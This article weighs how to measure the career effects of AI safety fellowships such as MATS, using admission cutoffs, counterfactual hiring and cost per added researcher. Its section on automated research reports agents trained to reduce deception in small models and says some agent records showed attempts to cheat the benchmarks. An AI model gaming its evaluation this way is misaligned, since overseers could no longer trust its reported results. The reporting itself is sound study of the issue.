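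Marius Hobbhahn says that Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, would not exist without MATS. He was already doing safety research on a grant and had paused his PhD, so MATS did not bring him into the field, but it gave him time to develop his ideas and a place to find his first colleagues. According to *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, 10% of MATS alumni from before 2025 have founded a safety organisation. A founder enlarges the field more than someone who takes an existing job, because a new organisation creates jobs for other people.

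A fellowship can also train people who go on to make AI more capable. In the 2024 report, 1.4% of alumni were doing this, while 49% worked on alignment or control for an organisation and 29% did alignment research independently. MATS later reported eight alumni in safety jobs for each one in capabilities, a much less favourable ratio.

A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued that even a far worse ratio would be acceptable, because so few people work on safety. With 10,000 capabilities researchers and 1,000 safety researchers, a programme that sent 500 people to each side would lower the field's ratio of capabilities to safety researchers from 10:1 to 7:1. This is reassuring only if that ratio is what matters. If the danger comes from how soon somebody builds a very powerful system, 500 more people building it could do more harm than 500 safety researchers can undo.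 Another reader worried that much alignment research also helps companies build more capable systems, which a count of job titles would not show.

### Comparing people on either side of the line

Thomas-Walters proposes a regression discontinuity, which compares people just above an admission line with people just below it. Suppose a fellowship scores its applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with at least 70. Comparing everyone admitted with everyone rejected would be very misleading, because an applicant who scored 95 would probably do better than one who scored 30 even without the fellowship. But an applicant who scored 71 is hardly different from one who scored 69, apart from having attended the fellowship.

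The evaluator plots the share of people who work in AI safety 18 months later against their original scores. The share will probably rise gradually as scores rise. If it jumps at 70, the fellowship is the likely reason. With $S$ for the score, $c$ for the line, and $Y$ equal to 1 for people who work in the field and 0 for everyone else, the effect is

$$\tau=\lim_{s\downarrow c}\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s]-\lim_{s\uparrow c}\mathbb{E}[Y\mid S=s].$$

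This means the expected share just above the line minus the expected share just below it. The evaluator can find most careers on LinkedIn and most papers in conference proceedings without surveying anyone. The programmes would need applicants' consent or another legal basis to use their scores this way.

The method works best if scores near the cutoff are partly luck, and they seem to be. In one exercise, a senior researcher judged how promising 60 junior AI safety researchers were, then rated them again some time later. The average rating barely moved, but individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37 points on a ten-point scale. The two people who turned out best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

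The formula MATS used for its 2026 summer cohort shows how little can separate two applicants. About 2,200 people applied. For applicants who wanted to do experimental research, a language model scored research skills ($R$), technical execution ($T$) and soft skills ($F$), and MATS combined the scores as

$$S=0.50R+0.35T+0.15F.$$

An applicant with marks out of ten of 6, 7 and, for soft skills, 8 would get a weighted score of 6.65. With a 7 for soft skills, she would get 6.50. If the cutoff were 6.6, that one point would decide whether any mentor read her application.

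But only about 120 of the roughly 600 people who passed this line got offers, based on how the mentors they chose to apply to ranked them. An evaluator could still estimate the effect of attending by dividing the jump in the chance of a safety career at the line by the jump in the chance of admission. If passing raised the chance of admission by ten percentage points and the chance of a safety career by one, attending would raise the chance of a safety career by ten points. But people who barely passed probably had little chance of an offer, so the estimate would be very imprecise. Comparing the last people each mentor accepted with the first people on the waiting list would be more useful.

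### From 100 places to two researchers

Even a perfect regression discontinuity would measure only how the training affects participants' careers. It would not measure how much the training adds to the research, because a participant may take a job that someone equally good would otherwise have done.

| | People |
|---|---|
| Places on the programme | 100 |
| Participants who enter the field (60%) | 60 |
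| Participants who would have entered anyway, judging by near-miss applicants (50%) | 50 |
| Additional entrants | 10 |
| Additional entrants in posts that equally good candidates would otherwise have filled (four in five) | 8 |
| Researchers added to the field | 2 |

In one line, this is

$$100\times(0.60-0.50)\times(1-0.80)=2.$$

The programme could truthfully advertise a placement rate of 60%, although it added only two researchers for every 100 participants. MATS's stipend and computing budget come to $39,000 per fellow over 12 weeks. If the programme spent that much on each of 100 people, it would pay $65,000 per placement but almost $2 million per added researcher. Part of that money buys the research that fellows do during the programme, so not all of it is a recruitment cost.

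The result depends heavily on the share of posts that somebody else would have filled. If that share were half instead of four-fifths, the programme would add five researchers, at $780,000 each. Programmes have published almost nothing about this share. The closest thing Thomas-Walters found was a remark by 80,000 Hours that 15 of its headhunting placements went to candidates the employer had not otherwise been considering.

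She suggests asking hiring managers, when they hire someone, who else was on the final list and what they would have done if this person had not applied. Answering would take a few minutes. The answers would be guesses, but a manager who has just compared the candidates can guess much better than the person who got the job.

The first half of the calculation needs a lot of people. To detect a difference between 60% and 50% with the usual 80% power, the number required on each side of the line is roughly

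$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.6\times0.4+0.5\times0.5)}{(0.6-0.5)^2}\approx 384.$$

ARENA admits about 30 people at a time and LASR Labs 12 to 16, and only some of them score close to the admission cutoff. A full regression discontinuity needs even more people, because it also has to estimate how careers change with the score. Thomas-Walters therefore wants programmes to pool their data. An employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism feared that a study too small to detect a realistic effect would find no significant difference, and that people would conclude the programmes don't work.

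Applicants whom MATS narrowly rejects also often apply to Astra, a similar fellowship in Berkeley, or to one of the 20 or so others. If they get into Astra, comparing them with MATS fellows shows whether MATS is better than Astra, not whether it is better than no fellowship. Every programme could then look useless on its own, even if together they trained most of the field. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* suggests that programmes should send rejected applicants a list of alternatives and refer the strongest of these applicants to one another. That would help the applicants but make the comparison less informative. An evaluator would have to record what other training people had, and analyse separately those who had none.

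### What the programmes reply

Kidd says that MATS mainly tries to get talented people into AI safety jobs as fast as possible, and that it doesn't have to be the only reason they get there. Thomas-Walters replies that this makes evaluation easier, because the time people take to find a first job is simple to compare on either side of the admissions cutoff.

Getting people into the field sooner can matter nearly as much as recruiting new people if human research will matter for only a few more years. In the invented example, 50 people would have entered the field anyway. If the programme gets them there six months earlier, they do 25 more years of work in total, or five if someone else would have done four-fifths of it. The two added researchers contribute 60 years of work over 30-year careers. If human research matters for only three more years, they contribute at most six, which is close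 to the five gained from speed. Kidd's emphasis on speed makes sense given that he expects artificial general intelligence within a few years.

He gave the same reason for refusing a lottery, which a commenter from global health had suggested. MATS's mentors are volunteers who choose their own fellows, and there are fewer good mentors than good applicants. If MATS sent a leading researcher a fellow he had not chosen, it might waste the researcher's time or lose him as a mentor. This is a strong argument against a lottery, but, as Thomas-Walters pointed out, it doesn't apply to a study of past applicants. Kidd also said that new organisations and important research usually take another 6 to 18 months to appear, but MATS's early fellows finished long enough ago for both to have appeared by now.

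According to Kidd, Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's effect in detail several times without publishing the results. He thinks Coefficient Giving's staff may do this better than an independent evaluator, because judging research requires a lot of technical knowledge, and even experts disagree about whether training on human feedback has made AI safer. Expertise matters for judging the quality of someone's research, but it isn't needed to find out whether that person, or an applicant who narrowly missed a place, works in AI safety. One commenter added that a grant-maker tries to pick the best of the grants on offer, which is different from measuring what a programme caused. Unpublished investigations also can't help applicants choose between programmes or help programmes learn from one another.

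Another objection to focusing on applicants near the admission cutoff is that most of the benefit comes from a few people far above it. The person who rated ML4Good's applicants argued this about the program's three best participants. Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

Whether this answer works depends on how much a programme changes its best participant. Suppose one of 60 fellows will do as much valuable work as the other 59 together. If the fellowship raises her chance of entering the field by 5 percentage points and everyone else's by 10, she accounts for a third of the gain. If it raises hers by 50 points instead, she accounts for five-sixths. Studying near-miss applicants can't show which is true. Hobbhahn's case suggests a further problem. He would have counted as a safety researcher with or without MATS, so a count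 of researchers would have missed Apollo. Thomas-Walters accepts that her method is better for deciding whether a programme should grow from 60 places to 70 than whether it should exist.

The same ML4Good rater said that the program's admission cutoff is not arbitrary. Staff may decide that only 15 of 100 applicants are good enough and run the camp for 15, even though they could have taken 25. The method still works with a fixed standard, as long as the applicants just below it are nearly as good as those just above, and he expects the 15th and 16th applicants to be much alike.

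Other commenters argued that selection is itself a service to employers, who can spend less time assessing someone who got into a competitive fellowship. Thomas-Walters agreed and suggested asking employers what it would have cost them to find the same person.

Employers seem to value a mentor's assessment of a fellow. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, who trusted a reference from a researcher they knew more than interviews or publications. A fellowship gives a mentor three months to form an opinion. Some employers wanted four-week trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people but produce less research. Others thought three months was already too short to tell who could work independently. If selection is the main benefit, the first group is right that much of a long fellowship is an expensive way to assess people.

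A programme could run the proposed study privately and publish the result only if it was favourable. Thomas-Walters recommends that programmes announce their methods and the outcomes they will measure before anyone looks at the data, and that they leave the decision about who counts as working in AI safety to someone who doesn't know which applicants got in.

### Whether the field needs more junior researchers

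Nobody has measured how easily employers could find another good candidate, so the figure of four posts in five is invented. For junior posts, finding one is probably quite easy. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Weronika Żurek estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026, and that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. She had been in the field for four months and relied heavily on material from MATS, but fellows would be scarce only if her estimate of their number were several times too high.

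Many of these fellowships take fewer people than they have room for. If they have far too many applicants, their staff presumably think the remaining ones are not good enough or have no mentors for them. Żurek thinks the fellowships are probably turning away promising people, because reviewers have little time for each application and even good selection methods predict performance only moderately well.

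Żurek's account of a shortage of senior researchers to supervise juniors rests largely on interviews by MATS, which describes them as impressions and not as a quantitative study. Some large organisations could have supervised more people, though, but had limits on staff numbers. MATS trains junior researchers, so it has an interest in finding that employers rely on fellowships. Its finding that employers have trouble absorbing juniors is more convincing because it goes against that interest.

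The field was already short of senior people in 2023, when Justen, Base and Li asked 54 AI safety experts what kinds of people it needed. The 19 who replied most wanted information security experts, and many asked for more senior people. But they also wanted promising PhD students in machine learning, whom the technical experts among them ranked equal to security experts. So in 2023, people in the field still thought it was short of at least some kinds of junior people.

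Training juniors could eventually fix the shortage of supervisors, since today's fellows may be able to supervise others in a few years. Until then, it takes up the time of the few supervisors there are. MATS has about 100 mentors for 120 fellows. A mentor who spends half a day a week with one fellow for 12 weeks gives up six days of her own research. That time is well spent if the fellow becomes a good supervisor, but not if the fellow ends up competing with 50 others for the same post.

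A field-builder with access to hiring records could test much of this. Organisations have too few candidates if they advertise junior research posts for months and then advertise them again, and too few posts if they fill them in three weeks from 200 applications. Thomas-Walters has seen no public test of this kind and has asked employers for their data.

### Research that AI systems can do

AI agents may be another reason employers soon need fewer juniors. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that its agents had outscored experienced safety researchers at a common kind of alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave the agents ten known failures to reduce in small language models, including deception, flattery and leaking private information.

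An agent reads earlier research, proposes a training method, writes it up before seeing any results, and trains the model for about half an hour. A separate program then tests the model on several benchmarks and works out how much of the distance to a perfect score the method has closed:

$$\text{closed}=\frac{\text{score}-\text{baseline}}{\text{optimum}-\text{baseline}}.$$

A method that raises a model's score from 0.40 to 0.91 has closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score of 1. The agents have to improve the geometric mean across all the benchmarks, which is zero if the score on any benchmark fails to improve, so they can't succeed by doing very well on just one. Five agents work at the same time for up to 48 hours and can build on one another's results.

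For comparison, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in technical safety each had up to eight hours to devise a method. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers worked on, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap on average, while six researchers closed 20%. When Chen and colleagues gave agents a human idea to start from, those agents did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

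The agents had an advantage in the contest because they saw their scores and tried about 150 methods for each failure, whereas the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing how they performed. Because the scores are noisy, the best of 150 will also overstate how good that method is. Anthropic says that on deception the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, a much smaller lead than the averages suggest. Chen and colleagues do not regard the contest as a direct comparison.

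For an employer, though, the agents are attractive because they can try 150 methods. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while the researchers received $150 an hour. Running five agents for 48 hours costs $960, less than the $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's work, although this excludes the cost of the computers that train and test the models. Many fellows also try out variations on a known method, and employers told MATS that they currently prefer people who can do this quickly. They expect to need fewer junior staff for such work within two to five years.

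People still have to decide what to measure and whether to believe the result. The agents worked on failures that somebody had already defined and built benchmarks for, which isn't the case with new research problems. Anthropic notes that some failures are too rare or too new to have benchmarks, and that a method may have damaged abilities nobody tested. Anthropic also had the model that powered the agents check about 1,600 records of their work, and it found attempts to cheat in 39 of them.

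A newcomer can't necessarily do that. The employers in MATS's interviews said that experienced engineers notice when an AI system has written bad code, while juniors often accept it. So automation may raise the standard for a first job while removing the tasks people used to learn from. A reader of *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* guessed that half of the people who start studying AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems at research. Another replied that capable newcomers will use the same systems to learn faster, and that most of the field's effect comes from helping people understand the situation, not from technical research.

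Chen and colleagues did their study during Anthropic's research fellowship. They chose a question, built a fair test and worked out how the agents might cheat, all of which is harder to automate than trying another training method. A fellowship that gives its fellows this kind of work may stay useful longer than one that has them improve a score.

### Posts that researchers don't fill

Many fellows compete for research jobs while other posts stay empty. People who train staff for AI safety organisations say that a research post often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a post in operations or field-building may attract hundreds of applicants, of whom at most five meet its basic requirements. This evidence is anecdotal, and the trainers have an interest in more training for operations and field-building roles. But it is consistent with the list of programmes, nearly all of which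 train researchers.

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants. They give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and some say they have to leave good projects unfunded. A new grant-maker could therefore add more research than a new researcher, by funding work that would otherwise not happen. Training people directly for grant-making is hard because employers want people who already know the field well.

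Information security may suit career changers better. Nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board call for security skills, and very few programmes teach them. Ruth has spent years writing software for a bank. If that work included protecting its payment systems, she may be harder to replace at an AI company as a security engineer than as another ARENA graduate, and a course might help her most by telling her so.
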